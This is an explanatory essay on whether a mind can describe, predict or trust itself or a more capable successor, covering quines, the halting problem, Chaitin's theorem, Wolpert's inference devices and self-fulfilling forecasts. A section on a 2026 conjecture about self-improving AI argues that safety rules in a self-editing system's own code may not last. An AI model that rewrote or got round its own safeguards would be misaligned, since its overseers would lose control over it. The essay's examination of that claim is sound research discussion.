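# Self-reference and complexity limits on understanding oneself or a more capable successor

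## What it would mean for a mind to understand itself fully

Many people have argued that no mind can fully understand itself, or anything more complex than itself. The argument appears in philosophy of mind, neuroscience and discussions of artificial intelligence, and several theorems of logic and computer science seem to support it. Its best-known form is a saying usually attributed to the American physicist Emerson Pugh: "If the human brain were so simple that we could understand it ..."

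The attribution to Emerson Pugh depends on the account of his son George alone. In *Modern Adage*, a post to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, O'Toole (2016) traced the saying to *The Biological Origin of Human Values*, a 1977 book by George Edgin Pugh. Pugh put the lines at the head of a chapter and added in a footnote that they came from his father "around 1938". His father, Emerson Martindale Pugh (1896–1981), began teaching in 1920 at what is now Carnegie Mellon University and spent most of his research career on the magnetic behaviour of metals, according to his obituary in Physics Today (1982). He is easily confused with another son, Emerson William Pugh, who wrote a physics textbook with him. By 1980 other writers were attributing the line to the biologist Lyall Watson, and Today in Science History's *Emerson M. Pugh Quotes* lists others credited with it, including the mathematician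 Ian Stewart. Emerson Martindale Pugh is the most likely source, but O'Toole found nothing in print before 1977 to confirm the date.

The joke rests on an argument about resources, which *Ask LW*, a thread on the discussion forum LessWrong, states plainly at the start. The poster had heard from a friend that a physical system could use only the resources inside it to understand itself, so it could never understand the whole of itself. The poster suggests adding a second, larger brain that watches the first, then a third that watches the second, and so on forever. This does not work very well, because at every stage the outermost brain is unwatched. In one of two better replies, a commenter asks whether the friend had ever written a quine, a program that prints its own source code, and what he thought the difference was between understanding a thing and being able to specify it completely.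 In the other, a commenter accepts that no physical system can simulate itself in full detail, but points out that knowing the gas laws shows more understanding of a gas than simulating every particle would.

Both replies are reasonable. The first is about having a description and the second is about having a good summary, but the friend was probably thinking of neither.

### Four senses of full understanding

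A small example helps distinguish the meanings. *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (Shannon, 1950) described a program that picks its move by search. It lists its legal moves, then the opponent's replies to each, and so on to a fixed depth. It scores every position it reaches with a formula that mostly counts material (9 for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight, 1 for a pawn). Then it works backwards from those scores, assuming the opponent always picks the reply that is worst for the program, and plays the move with the best guaranteed score. Suppose a programmer has added a command that makes this program print its own code.

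The program then has a printout that describes it completely, and everything it will ever do follows from that description. Few people would call this understanding. Neuroscientists have a similar worry about their own field. An essay in Nautilus on the efforts to chart every connection in a brain expresses doubt that comprehension has kept pace with the size of the datasets.

A second meaning is prediction, which is called *self-prediction* when a system works out its own output before producing it. The chess program does this badly, because even with its whole code it cannot name its next move without searching, and by the time the search ends it has chosen the move. A spectator with the same code and a faster computer could know the move first, so the program lacks time or a shortcut rather than information.

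Explaining a system in fewer terms is a different kind of understanding. A commentator who says that a chess program gave up a knight to win a queen two moves later leaves out nearly everything that happened inside the machine but keeps what mattered. Similarly, Cook (2011) quotes the physicist Paul Dirac, who claimed to understand an equation when he could work out the characteristics of its solution without solving it. Scientists call the replacement of a detailed description by a shorter one that still follows its own rule *coarse-graining*, and the gas laws are the standard case. Either explanation or prediction can exist without the other. The gas laws explain without predicting the path of any molecule, while the neuroscientist Mark Humphries, in The Transmitter's *The limits of neuroscience*, observes that in artificial intelligence the ability to predict has far outstripped the ability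 to understand. Humphries also reports the more pessimistic view of the philosopher Colin McGinn, who argued that human minds lack the concepts needed to understand consciousness, much as an armadillo lacks the concepts for mathematics. McGinn may be right, but his claim is about which concepts a particular species can form. No theorem supports it, and its truth doesn't depend on the size of the brain.

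The last meaning is certainty that one's own reasoning is sound. Suppose the chess program sometimes announces a forced checkmate. Its announcements are sound if they are all true. If the programmer forgot the *en passant* rule, under which a pawn may capture an enemy pawn that has just advanced two squares past it, the program will occasionally announce a mate that such a capture would refute. Searching again will not reveal the mistake, because the program will use the same incomplete list of legal moves. A complete printout of the code will not reveal it either, unless the reader already knows the rules of chess.

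The saying about the brain is persuasive because it conflates these meanings. It is quite plausible that a brain cannot simulate all of its own neurons at full speed while also doing everything else it does. That limit would not settle whether it could write down its own wiring given enough paper, find laws that summarise its behaviour, or trust its arithmetic, each of which needs a separate argument.

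### Why a builder cares

These distinctions matter in practice when the thing to be understood is a *successor*, meaning a system that a human or another system builds or becomes, and that is usually more capable than its builder. Shannon anticipated the mildest case in Scientific American in February 1950, when he remarked that a chess machine might well beat the person who programmed it, and that a sufficiently annoyed designer could always weaken the program. Even after losing, that designer would still know the machine's goal.

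Two decades later, the philosopher Daniel Dennett described three ways a human opponent could try to predict such a machine in *Intentional Systems* (1971). The opponent can trace the physical state of the circuits, which would work in principle but is hopeless in practice. The opponent can follow the program's instructions, but Dennett thought the best chess computers of the day were already too complex for even their designers to predict that way. Or the opponent can ignore the insides, assume that the machine is trying to reach checkmate and knows where the pieces are, and work out its best move. Dennett called this last method the intentional stance and found that it worked when no other was manageable.

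He acknowledged its weaknesses. The goals may not single out one best move, the machine may have a design flaw, and the person predicting may be a worse player than the machine. The last weakness is the important one for successors, because anyone who could reliably predict a stronger player's moves could play just as well by making those moves. A weaker player can still say with some confidence that the machine will probably win.

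Dennett's opponent also has an advantage that the builder of a successor may lack. The opponent knows the goal from the rules of chess and reasons from it to the unknown move. A builder has the code and can watch as many moves as they like, but wants to find out the system's *objective*, meaning what its choices are organised to bring about, as distinct from the full detail of how it computes them. This is easy in Shannon's program. His scoring formula gives the king a value of 200, more than everything else on the board together, and this one number makes the program play for checkmate. If the 200 were changed to 2, the program would prefer winning a queen to winning the game. A reader of the code could spot the difference in a minute without being able to follow the search or play chess well.

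Nobody writes such a number into a neural network, whose behaviour comes from training. But the earlier example shows that knowing what a system is for and knowing what it will do next can differ enormously in difficulty. It also suggests that the builder, acting as *verifier* (whoever or whatever checks a claim about a system), might need much less than full understanding.

### Programs, proofs and the halting problem

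To say anything firmer takes a few tools from logic and computer science, most of them from the 1930s.

A program is a finite text, so we can number all programs and give one program to another as input. Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, used this to design a *universal machine*, a single fixed machine that can do the work of any other. Given the code of a program P and an input x, it outputs whatever P would output on x. Lecture slides from the University of Washington explain that at each step the machine decodes which operation P would have performed and simulates it. The machine's rules stay the same however long and intricate P is, and only the memory and running time it needs grow.

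This already rules out one reading of Pugh's saying, that a simple machine cannot follow another machine above some threshold of complexity. A person with a rule book, a pencil and unlimited paper can carry out, step by step, a program far more complex than a human head could hold, though doing so may take an impractical amount of paper and time.

A *formal system* is a fixed set of axioms and rules whose proofs can be checked mechanically. The mathematician David Hilbert demanded mechanical checking, and Gregory Chaitin's lecture *A Century of Controversy over the Foundations of Mathematics* presents Turing's machines as the answer to what "mechanical" ought to mean. In a rough analogy with chess, the starting position is the axioms, the legal moves are the rules, and the written record of a game is a proof that its final position can arise. Anyone who knows the rules can check the record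 move by move.

A formal system is *consistent* if it never proves both a statement and its negation, and *sound* if everything it proves is true. Soundness implies consistency, because a statement and its negation cannot both be true, but a consistent system can still prove false statements. The chess program that lacks the *en passant* rule is consistent, since it never reports that a position both is and is not a forced mate, but it is unsound because some of its reports are false.

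A family of yes-or-no questions is *decidable* if some single algorithm answers every question in the family correctly, and *undecidable* if none does. The terms apply to families rather than single questions because, for any one question, some program trivially prints the right answer, even if nobody knows which program it is. A decidable question can still be infeasible to answer. Whether White can force a win from a given chess position is decidable, because the rules end every game after finitely many moves and a machine could in principle examine every continuation. But Shannon put the number of continuations from the opening position at about 10^120, and estimated that a machine checking a million a second would need over 10^90 years to choose its first move. (His own figures give about 10^106.) Perfect chess is therefore out of reach for reasons unrelated to undecidability or self-reference,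 and much confusion about the limits of minds comes from mixing up infeasibility and undecidability.

The standard example of an undecidable family is the *halting problem*, the problem of determining whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input or run forever. *Did Turing Prove the Undecidability of the Halting Problem?* (Hamkins and Nenu, 2024) presents the usual proof. Suppose that some program H always answers correctly, so that H(p, x) is "yes" if program p halts on input x and "no" if it does not. We can use H to build a new program q that takes any program p as input and computes H(p, p), the answer to whether p halts when given its own code. If the answer is "yes", q goes into an endless loop. If the answer is "no", q stops at once. When q is run on its own code, it therefore halts if and only if H(q, q) is "no", meaning that it halts if and only if it does not halt.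 This is a contradiction, so H cannot exist.

The proof uses a *diagonal argument*, which constructs an object that differs from what a proposed predictor predicts for it, or from every entry in a proposed list. The name comes from the diagonal of a table with every program down the side and every program's code along the top, in the same order. Each cell records whether the row's program halts on the column's code. The program q does the opposite of each diagonal entry, so it differs from every row in at least one cell. But q is itself a program and must have a row, which is a contradiction. Georg Cantor used the same method in the nineteenth century to show that no list contains every infinite sequence of 0s and 1s.

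In 1936 Turing proved that it is undecidable whether a machine goes on printing digits forever, and then that it is undecidable whether a machine ever prints a given symbol. His machines never halt, but Hamkins and Nenu show that the second problem is essentially the halting problem. They find the familiar argument in a 1952 book by Stephen Kleene and the phrase "halting problem" in a 1958 book by Martin Davis. As late as 1965, the computer scientist Christopher Strachey reported that he had never seen a proof in print. Turing had once explained one to him in a railway carriage, but Strachey had forgotten the details, so he published a short version built around a three-line routine (Strachey, 1965).

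The program q contains H and is built to contradict it. A different checker may handle q without trouble, but some other program will defeat that checker. The proof doesn't show that a checker must fail often, or that it must fail on programs anyone would want to write. The chess program clearly finishes every turn, because it searches to a fixed depth and then moves. Many programs that run forever are also easy to catch, because a machine that returns to exactly the same state will repeat the same steps forever. Hamkins and Nenu locate the difficulty in programs that run forever without repeating themselves, such as a search for the next pair of twin primes if no more exist.

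Applying the halting problem to minds requires the same care. Hamkins and Nenu quote the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who reads the proof of its undecidability as a formal version of an old argument against perfect introspection. If you could work out what you were going to do in ten seconds, you could then do something else. They also quote Douglas Hofstadter, who takes Turing's work to show that fully fathoming even oneself "quickly leads to absurdities and paradoxes". Aaronson's reading stays close to the mathematics, since it is about prediction by a system that is free to react to the prediction. Hofstadter's goes well beyond the mathematics, because the halting problem doesn't prevent a system from printing its own code or describing its own behaviour in broad terms.

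Diagonal arguments apply beyond the halting problem. Gödel's incompleteness theorems use one to show limits on proof. Rice's theorem extends undecidability to every non-trivial *semantic property*, meaning a property of what a program does rather than how its code is written. A property is trivial if all programs have it or none do. An objective looks very much like a semantic property, so these theorems often come up when people discuss checking an AI.

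Two questions remain. Which of the supposed limits on describing, predicting, explaining and trusting oneself hold for any system, however large or clever? And do those limits still apply when a builder needs to know only what its successor is trying to achieve?

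## Whether a system can contain a complete description of itself

The usual argument against complete self-knowledge starts from the premise that a complete model must be at least as complex as the thing it models, or it would leave something out. A system's model of itself is only a part of that system, and a part is simpler than the whole, so no system can hold a complete model of itself. If this argument is sound, it applies even more strongly to a builder who wants a complete model of a successor, because that model would have to fit inside someone simpler than the successor.

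Both premises sound obvious, but the argument is valid only if "complex" means the same thing throughout, and in the best-known attempt at a proof it does not. People sometimes cite the good regulator theorem of control theory to support the claim that a model must match its object, but that theorem is about controllers, not self-description.

In *The Sensory Order* (1952), the economist Friedrich Hayek treated the brain as a machine for sorting things into classes and concluded that "no explaining agent can ever explain objects of its own kind". He measured an object's complexity by the number of headings under which the machine classifies it. If there are n headings, and an object may or may not fall under each, the machine must be able to respond differently to roughly 2^n combinations, and he took that number as the machine's complexity. With 30 headings, it is more than a billion. His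 simplest illustration is a machine that sorts objects by length. Each object has one length, but the machine needs a different response for each of many lengths. Another is a calculator that can display nothing above 999,999,999. Half a billion different pairs of numbers add up to that figure alone, so the number of different sums the calculator can perform is far larger than any number it can display.

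The arithmetic is correct, but it compares two different quantities, the number of features an object has and the number of responses the machine could ever give. A row of 30 switches can register any of a billion objects, yet a complete description of the row takes one sentence. Hayek had a better, related point. A machine able to tell apart every possible machine of its own kind would need more states than it has, because there are more than k possible machines with k states. But to describe itself, a system has to represent only one of those machines.

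Hayek did allow that a more complex brain might explain ours, and that humans might even build a machine that reproduced the action of the brain and predicted what the brain would do. They would be like someone who builds a calculator and cannot say in advance what answers it will give, only that the answers will satisfy certain conditions. He called this kind of knowledge an "explanation of the principle". Most people have this kind of knowledge about clocks. They know how the works turn the hands at a constant speed, but could not say exactly how fast a particular clock will run before someone has built it. Hayek thought we would never get beyond an explanation of the principle for human minds.

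### Maps and programs that contain themselves

Hayek had another argument that does not depend on counting classes. A complete account of the mind's picture of the world would have to include that picture, then a picture of the picture, and so on without end. The American philosopher Josiah Royce had given the standard illustration half a century earlier, in *The One, the Many, and the Infinite*. Suppose someone levels a patch of English ground and draws on it a perfect map of England, showing every detail of the surface. The map is now one of those details, so it must contain a map of itself, which must contain another. If any map in the series lacked a smaller one inside it, the map of England would be incomplete.

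Royce took from the mathematician Richard Dedekind the definition of an infinite system as one that can be matched, element for element, with a part of itself. He thought that a self, fully expressed, would be infinite in this sense, so he was not arguing that a complete self-description is impossible. A finite system, however, cannot be matched this way with only part of itself. If England consists of finitely many grains of soil and the map needs one grain for each grain it shows, a map that covers only part of England will run out of grains. Brains and computers are finite, so no brain or computer can contain an element-for-element copy of itself with anything left over.

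But a description need not be a copy. A note in the corner of the map reading "repeat the whole map here, at a thousandth of the scale" takes a few words and settles every level of the nest. Programs can use a similar trick. Here is one in English:

> Write the following phrase twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following phrase twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who obeys this instruction ends up with exactly the text they started from. The same idea takes two lines in the programming language Python:

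```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
print(s % s)
```

The first line stores a text template for the whole program under the name `s`. The template consists of the opening of the first line, a gap (`%r`) for the stored text, a line break (`\n`), and the second line. (Inside a template, Python needs two percent signs to produce one.) The second line of the program fills the gap with the template itself, in quotation marks, and prints the result, which matches the two lines above character for character.

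The template avoids a regress by containing a gap instead of a copy of itself. The program fills the gap by using the template's text again as data. The template takes up 21 of the program's 39 characters.

In 1938 the logician Stephen Kleene proved that a program can do anything with its own text that it could do with any other text. This is his *second recursion theorem*, and Jones (2013), in *A Swiss Pocket Knife for Computability*, gives a clear statement of it. Take any program p that expects two inputs, a program text and some data d. Then there is a program p\* that expects only d and does what p would do if someone also gave it the text of p\*:

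p\*(d) = p(p\*, d)

The proof needs a *specialiser* S, which takes a program and a value and returns a new program with that value filled in as the first input. Let r be the program that takes a text q and data d, computes S(q, q), and runs p on the result and d. Let p\* be S(r, r), which is r with its own text filled in. Running p\* on d means running r on its own text and d, so r computes S(r, r), which is p\*, and runs p on p\* and d, as required.

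If p prints its first input, then p\* prints itself. If p compares its two inputs, p\* can recognise its own text among others, which is one of Jones's examples. It could also count its own instructions or search itself for errors. Whether it can work out its own output in advance is a separate problem. p\* contains the working parts of p and of the specialiser, plus a stored copy of r, so it is only about twice as long as p, plus a fixed amount.

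John von Neumann found the same arrangement for physical machines in the late 1940s, as Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) recount in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*. His self-reproducing automaton has a constructor that builds whatever a blueprint describes, a copier that duplicates a blueprint without interpreting it, and a controller. Given a blueprint of all three, the controller runs the copier, gives one copy to the constructor, and attaches the other to the finished machine. The blueprint does not have to describe itself, because the copier duplicates it. Royce's endless nest also has a finite description. Durand and Romashchenko (2019), in *The expressiveness of quasiperiodic and minimal shifts of finite type*, use finite sets of square tiles with coloured edges that can cover the plane only by forming larger blocks. These blocks fit together as the original tiles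 do, so they form still larger blocks, and so on forever.

Why the argument from size fails depends on how we measure complexity. If complexity means length, a model can be simpler than its object, since 21 characters and a Python interpreter determine all 39. A fairer measure is *Kolmogorov complexity*, written K(x), the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x. A string of a million zeros is very simple by this measure, and a record of a million coin tosses almost certainly is not. Under this measure, a complete description must be as complex as its object, give or take a fixed amount, but a part need not be simpler than the whole. Two copies of a book are hardly more complex than one. A part can even be much more complex than the whole. A few lines of code can print every string of a thousand bits, but most of those strings have no description much shorter than a thousand bits.

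### What a finite memory cannot hold

A machine still cannot reliably store its full current state along with anything else. A machine with N bits of memory can be in 2^N different states. Suppose it sets aside k bits for some other job and uses the remaining N − k to record its complete current state. The record can take only 2^(N−k) forms, so some different states must share a record. Compression can shorten the records of some states, such as a nearly empty memory, but no scheme can shorten every possible state and keep them all distinct.

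The limit applies to a snapshot of everything in memory at one moment. A program is usually much shorter than the memory it runs in and stays the same while it runs, so a machine can easily store a copy of its own program. It can also keep a description too long to fit in memory in outside storage and read it piece by piece.

A neural network with a trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), stored at 16 bits each, makes a 2-terabyte file. The file fits on an ordinary hard disk, and a computer that reads 500 megabytes a second can read it in a little over an hour. Unless the parameters are very repetitive, the network could not memorise this file and also know anything else. Reading the file as text would be slow. Language models read in tokens, chunks about the size of a short word, and can take in only a limited number at once. If each parameter took one token and the model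 could take in a million tokens, it would see a millionth of itself at a time. At 10,000 tokens a second, reading the whole file would take just over three years, though a thousand copies sharing the work would finish in about 28 hours. These are engineering limits, and no logical principle prevents them from being relaxed.

### What Chaitin's theorem adds

A better candidate for a deep limit comes from Gregory Chaitin, who showed in the early 1970s that for every sound formal system there is a number c such that the system cannot prove that any particular string has Kolmogorov complexity greater than c, even though all but finitely many strings do. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) gives an example with made-up figures. If the bound for the standard axioms of set theory were 5,000 bits, the overwhelming majority of 6,000-bit strings would exceed it, but the axioms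 could not prove this of any of them. *Around Kolmogorov complexity* (2015) estimates that the real bound for arithmetic or set theory is at most about 100,000 bits, for most natural ways of measuring complexity.

*Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008) sketches the proof, which also relies on self-reference. It uses a program that searches the system's theorems until it finds one of the form "K(x) is greater than n", and then prints that x. The program has to contain the axioms, the search routine and the number n. Since n takes only about log₂ n bits to write down, the whole program is much shorter than n bits when n is large. The search can never succeed, because if it did, this short program would print a string that, according to a true theorem, no program that short can print.

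The complexity of a larger successor, such as the 2-terabyte network, is almost certainly far above 100,000 bits (12.5 kilobytes). But nobody reasoning from the axioms of set theory could prove that no 12.5-kilobyte program prints the entire file.

A builder can work within this limit, because Chaitin's theorem concerns only proofs that no short description exists, and leaves open what else one can prove about a complicated object. Chaitin once concluded more broadly that axioms of a given complexity cannot yield a theorem of substantially greater complexity. *On Chaitin's Heuristic Principle and Halting Probability* (2023) reviews the objections, including Fallis's 1996 observation that every sound formal system proves infinitely many formulas more complex than itself. For example, ordinary arithmetic proves "x = x" for every number x, including numbers with a trillion random digits. Similarly,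 one could still prove that Shannon's fixed-depth chess program finishes its turn even if someone added a terabyte of random numbers to its scoring table.

The bound also doesn't rank reasoners by how much they can know. Chaitin tied it to the complexity of the formal system, but *Kolmogorov Complexity in perspective. Part I* (2010) reports the philosopher Panu Raatikainen's objection that it depends heavily on the programming language used to measure complexity. If anything, the theorem fits poorly with Pugh's saying about the brain. A reasoner with fixed axioms can prove plenty about an object more complex than those axioms, though it generally cannot prove that the object is more complex.

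### A proposed introspection threshold

Von Neumann remarked that machines below some critical size can only build simpler machines, while those above it can build equally or more complex ones. Starting from this remark, Zhang and colleagues conjectured in July 2026 that AI has a similar "introspection threshold". On their view, a system can sustain its own improvement without outside help only if it can recover a complete enough description of itself, simulate that description for a limited number of steps, and use the outcome to choose its next modification.

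Their main support is a proof that any system able to edit any region of its own code in any way must contain a complete description of that code. They reason that if such a system is asked to make an edit that changes nothing, it must output its own complete code. A finite text cannot include a literal copy of itself as a smaller part, so the system must generate the code from a stored description, as the Python program does. They assume that nobody supplies the code from outside and that the system itself computes each edit.

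The proof has a gap because it assumes that a system changes itself by writing out a whole new copy. A program that overwrites one byte of a 2-terabyte file in place doesn't have to produce the other bytes. The assumption about whether the description is supplied from outside the system matters more in practice. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that an operator who feeds a model its own weights removes the need for the special structure, though they would not then call the system autonomous. But the weights of any deployed model are already stored in a file, and reading it requires only permission, not a new level of complexity. Jones describes a programming language with a symbol that stands for the text of the running program, which is easy to provide because the interpreter already has that text. Zhang and colleagues also argue that a network's description of itself can only be approximate,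 since weights are numerical rather than symbolic. This seems mistaken for digital networks, because a 16-bit number is a string of 16 symbols that computers copy exactly.

They also prove a converse: a program with the introspective structure can reach every possible program through a series of self-edits. They infer that no safety rule written into the program's code is guaranteed to last, so safeguards must be kept where the program cannot write. But under their definitions, the editing rule stored in each version of a program determines the next version. A program whose rule is "change nothing" fits those definitions and stays the same forever. The proof avoids this case by substituting a different rule, one that goes through all possible texts in order. It therefore shows that some program of this type could reach any given code, not that every such program can. Keeping safeguards out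 of a system's reach may still be good advice.

Zhang and colleagues find that current language models have partial knowledge of their own abilities, predict their own behaviour poorly and detect their own errors unreliably. They conclude that nobody has shown a model to be past the threshold. They have no numerical measure of where the threshold lies, which makes the conjecture hard to test. Much of their evidence that self-improvement stalls after a few rounds comes from papers published in 2023 and 2024, so it is a poor guide to the models of late 2026. In several of those papers, the models had trouble judging which changes were improvements, and a complete copy of their weights would not obviously have helped.

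### Description and understanding

A system that edits itself needs to know what an edit will do, but it can't read this directly from its own text. Kavvos (2017), in *On the Semantics of Intensionality and Intensional Recursion*, distinguishes the description of a computation from its behaviour. Two programs with different texts can behave identically on every input. Kavvos gives the example of computer viruses, some of which make decisions only by matching patterns in the code they encounter, regardless of what that code does. Similarly, the Python program above reproduces its own text perfectly but has no means of working out even whether it will stop. Kleene's theorem would let a programmer add any analysis to it, but the programmer would have to supply that analysis.

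In *Understanding the complexity of the mind*, Maguire and Maguire (2011) equate understanding with compression. Kepler's three laws are a better theory than Ptolemy's epicycles because they describe the same planetary observations more briefly. Nobody can explain the numbers from a roulette wheel, because no description of them is shorter than the full list. By this standard, a 2-terabyte file of weights is a complete description but provides hardly any understanding. The Maguires suspect that the mind falls between these two cases, as a "deep" object whose patterns no finite effort can exhaust, so that each new simplification takes more effort and explains less than the one before.

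They offer this as speculation. Their appeal to Gödel's and Turing's theorems does not establish it, because neither theorem is about how far a description of a brain can be compressed. Even if returns did diminish, the early returns would remain. Kepler's laws, for example, omit nearly everything about Mars, including what it is made of, but still give a good estimate of where it will be next year.

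## Whether a system can predict its own decisions

People and programs can react to forecasts about themselves, and some react in a way that makes every such forecast wrong. Astronomers can predict where Mars will be next year partly because it does not react to their forecasts.

In *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, Ismael (2019) describes a box with a red light and a green light. The box takes in a prediction of which light it will flash and then flashes the other one, so any prediction it is given will be wrong. Such a box is easy to build and needs no randomness.

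The same thing happens if the predictor is part of the machine. Suppose an agent has to choose 0 or 1. It first runs a routine that predicts its choice, and then it chooses the other number. Whichever number the routine outputs will be wrong. Neither a faster computer nor a perfect copy of the agent's own code would help. The proof that the halting problem is undecidable uses the same trick.

In *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, Rummens and Cuypers (2009) identify two conditions that let a system defeat predictions of its actions. The prediction has to reach the system, and the system has to be disposed to do the opposite. A correct prediction P of an action A needs P = A, but the two conditions make A = not-P, so the prediction can't be correct. If either condition is missing, the argument fails. An observer who doesn't reveal the prediction can therefore predict the contrarian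 agent correctly. Even the agent can, in a sense, know what it will do. Suppose its prediction routine outputs 0 whenever it finds no consistent answer. Anyone who knows this, including the agent, can work out that the agent will choose 1. But the agent can't enter 1 as the prediction that its choice depends on.

Rummens and Cuypers write the condition for a correct prediction as P = f(P), where P is the prediction and f is the rule by which the system responds to it. Cases with a solution seem common, though Rummens and Cuypers regard them as exceptional. With two options there are only four possible rules: always choose 0, always choose 1, do as predicted, and do the opposite. Only the last has no correct prediction. With many options, about 63 per cent of all possible rules allow at least one correct prediction. We can't learn which rules real agents follow by counting the possible ones,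 but few people are contrarian about most of their decisions.

If an agent does whatever is predicted, more than one prediction can be correct. In *Rational Feedback*, Reaber imagines a mind-reader who will snap her fingers if and only if you believe she will. Whether you believe she will or believe she won't, you will be right, so the evidence seems to leave you free to choose either belief.

### From Popper to Wolpert

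Karl Popper gave three arguments against self-prediction in 1950, which Rummens and Cuypers summarise. In two of them, he claims that a physical predictor cannot describe its own act of describing, or hold enough information about itself. Self-printing programs weaken these arguments as they apply to the predictor's code, although no finite machine can store its whole current state along with anything else. In the other argument, which uses Gödel's incompleteness theorems, a machine has to predict whether it will later be able to answer a certain mathematical question about the consistency of its own information. Rummens and Cuypers reply that a designer could make the machine return an error message to all mathematical questions, which it could easily predict. Takács draws a much stronger conclusion from this line of thought, that an omniscient predictor cannot exist "even in a Platonic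 sense", but the silent observer outside the system is a counterexample.

Donald MacKay, a Scottish neuroscientist, made a different argument in 1960. He assumed for the sake of argument that the brain is completely deterministic and that every change of belief involves a physical change in it. *A Critical Analysis of Donald M. MacKay's Contribution to Theology and Science* (Coghill, 2023) reconstructs his reasoning. Suppose a scientist reads the complete state of the part of your brain that stores your beliefs, and predicts from it what you will do. If you come to believe the scientist's description, your brain changes and the description is out of date. The scientist can correctly believe the description, and so can you afterwards, but you cannot correctly believe it at the time. MacKay concluded that the prediction has no claim to your "unconditional assent". *Scientific Beliefs about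 Oneself* (MacKay, 1970) uses this phrase to mean assent to which the theory and data logically commit you, as they do with the date of an eclipse.

The scientist could instead allow for the effect of telling you, and look for a description that will become true if you believe it. MacKay agreed that you would be right to believe such a description, but argued that you would not be wrong to disbelieve it, because your disbelief would make it false. Coghill replies that if the scientist predicted he would have the full English breakfast without beans at a hotel, he would believe it, because he would never have beans. Some people can't disbelieve some predictions about themselves, and MacKay's argument gives them no reason to try. The argument does establish the much weaker claim that a correct description of someone's beliefs may stop being correct when that person hears it.

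Thomas Breuer's *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements* (1995) proves that no observer can distinguish all the present states of a system that includes the observer. The result holds in classical and quantum physics, whether or not the system is deterministic. According to *Quantum Information and Wave function Collapse* (2008), an observer cannot tell two states of the whole system apart if both leave the observer in the same state, and at least one such pair always exists. For example, a robot with N bits of memory has 2^N states, but a room containing the robot and one lamp has twice as many, so at least two states of the room must leave the robot in the same state. Someone outside the room could tell all the room's states apart. The robot may still be able to tell whether the lamp is on, and Breuer's theorem does not rule out that the robot can predict what it will do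 next.

The physicist David Wolpert assumed even less about the world. Wolpert (2007), in *Physical limits of inference*, treats observation, prediction and memory as the same kind of process, and Wolpert (2017), in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, gives a simpler version of the mathematics. Let u be a complete history of the universe. An *inference device* is a pair of functions of u. The setup X(u) records how the device starts out, including the question it is considering, and the conclusion Y(u) is its answer, with 1 for yes and −1 for no. The device infers a quantity Γ(u) if, for every value γ that Γ can take, there is some setup x that guarantees a correct answer to the question "Is Γ equal to γ?":

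whenever X(u) = x, Y(u) = 1 if Γ(u) = γ, and Y(u) = −1 if not.

Wolpert's first theorem is that every device has some quantity it cannot infer. Wolpert proves this by taking the quantity to be the device's own answer. The device then faces, in effect, the question "Will you answer no to this question?" and is wrong whether it answers yes or no.

His second theorem is that no two *distinguishable* devices can each infer the other's answer. Two devices are distinguishable if every setup of one can occur together with every setup of the other. Suppose two such devices, Alice and Bob, are set up so that Alice reports whether Bob's answer is yes, and Bob reports whether Alice's answer is no. Their answers match if Alice is right and differ if Bob is right, so they can't both be right. One of them may still be able to infer the other's answer.

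These theorems hold even in a finite universe without chaos or quantum mechanics, and for devices with any amount of computing power. They assume that a device always answers yes or no, and that success means being right in every history with the chosen setup. They therefore don't cover a device that may say "I don't know", or one that is right 99 times in 100. Wolpert takes the first theorem to refute, in a limited sense, Laplace's claim that a vast enough intellect could predict the whole future. The theorem holds even if the device answers after the event, so it is not really about foresight, and it leaves open whether a device could predict the weather perfectly.

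### The cost in time

A contrarian needs time to find out what the prediction is. The philosopher Michael Scriven argued in the 1960s that nobody could predict a sufficiently well-informed person who wanted to avoid prediction, because that person could repeat the predictor's calculation and then do the opposite. Lewis and Richardson, in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, found a hidden premise: that both sides have time to finish. The predictor has to calculate what the avoider will do, which includes the avoider's calculation of the prediction, which includes the predictor's calculation, and so on. For any given predictor, some avoider can calculate enough to win, and for any given avoider, some predictor can. It does not follow that any one avoider could beat every predictor. (The red and green box gets round this problem because someone simply hands it the prediction.)

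Lloyd (2013), in *A Turing test for free will*, makes the role of time precise with a method that Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns published in 1965. The method sets a deadline for every program and counts a failure to answer by then as "no". A computer can then always find out a program's answer by running it until the deadline, but no general method can do this in markedly less time than the deadline allows.

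Suppose the deadline is a million steps, and a predictor H can tell within 900,000 steps what any program will answer. As in the halting proof, we can build a program q that uses H to predict what a program will answer when given its own text, and then gives the opposite answer. When q runs on its own text, it has H's prediction by step 900,000 and reverses it before the deadline, so H is wrong. A predictor that needs two million steps avoids this contradiction. In that case q is still running the predictor at the deadline, and because not having answered by then counts as "no", the predictor can correctly report "no" later.

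By the *time hierarchy theorem*, computers can solve some problems in a given time that they cannot solve in markedly less. It follows that no general method lets a program learn its own output much faster than by producing it. Lloyd concludes that simulating your own decision-making is less efficient than simply making the decision.

Lloyd goes further than the theorem when he adds that predicting our decisions takes, on average, at least as much effort as making them. The theorem implies only that every general method is slow on some programs. It doesn't cover averages over the decisions people actually make. Lloyd himself gives a good counterexample. He used to have lunch with his wife at a restaurant in Santa Fe, where he would study the menu for a long time and then always order the half plate of chile rellenos. He felt that anything was possible until he chose, but his wife knew exactly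 what he would order. She didn't need to simulate his deliberation, and he could have predicted the order himself by remembering his previous lunches.

### Forecasts that remain true when people hear them

In *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani found that, under fairly mild conditions, a public forecast can come true even when people react to it. Herbert Simon reached the same conclusion that year in *Bandwagon and Underdog Effects and the Possibility of Election Predictions*.

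Suppose that a forecast of p per cent for a candidate makes some supporters stay at home, so that the candidate gets 70 − p/4 per cent. A forecast of 60 per cent is then wrong, because it produces a result of 55 per cent, but a forecast of 56 per cent produces a result of 56 per cent and is correct. A forecast that equals the result it produces is called a *fixed point*.

A fixed point exists whenever the result changes without jumps as the forecast changes. The result cannot be lower than a forecast of 0 per cent or higher than a forecast of 100 per cent, so the two must be equal at some forecast from 0 to 100 per cent. Both papers used a more general theorem by the mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer, which also covers forecasts of several quantities at once. To find the right number, the forecaster still has to know how people will react.

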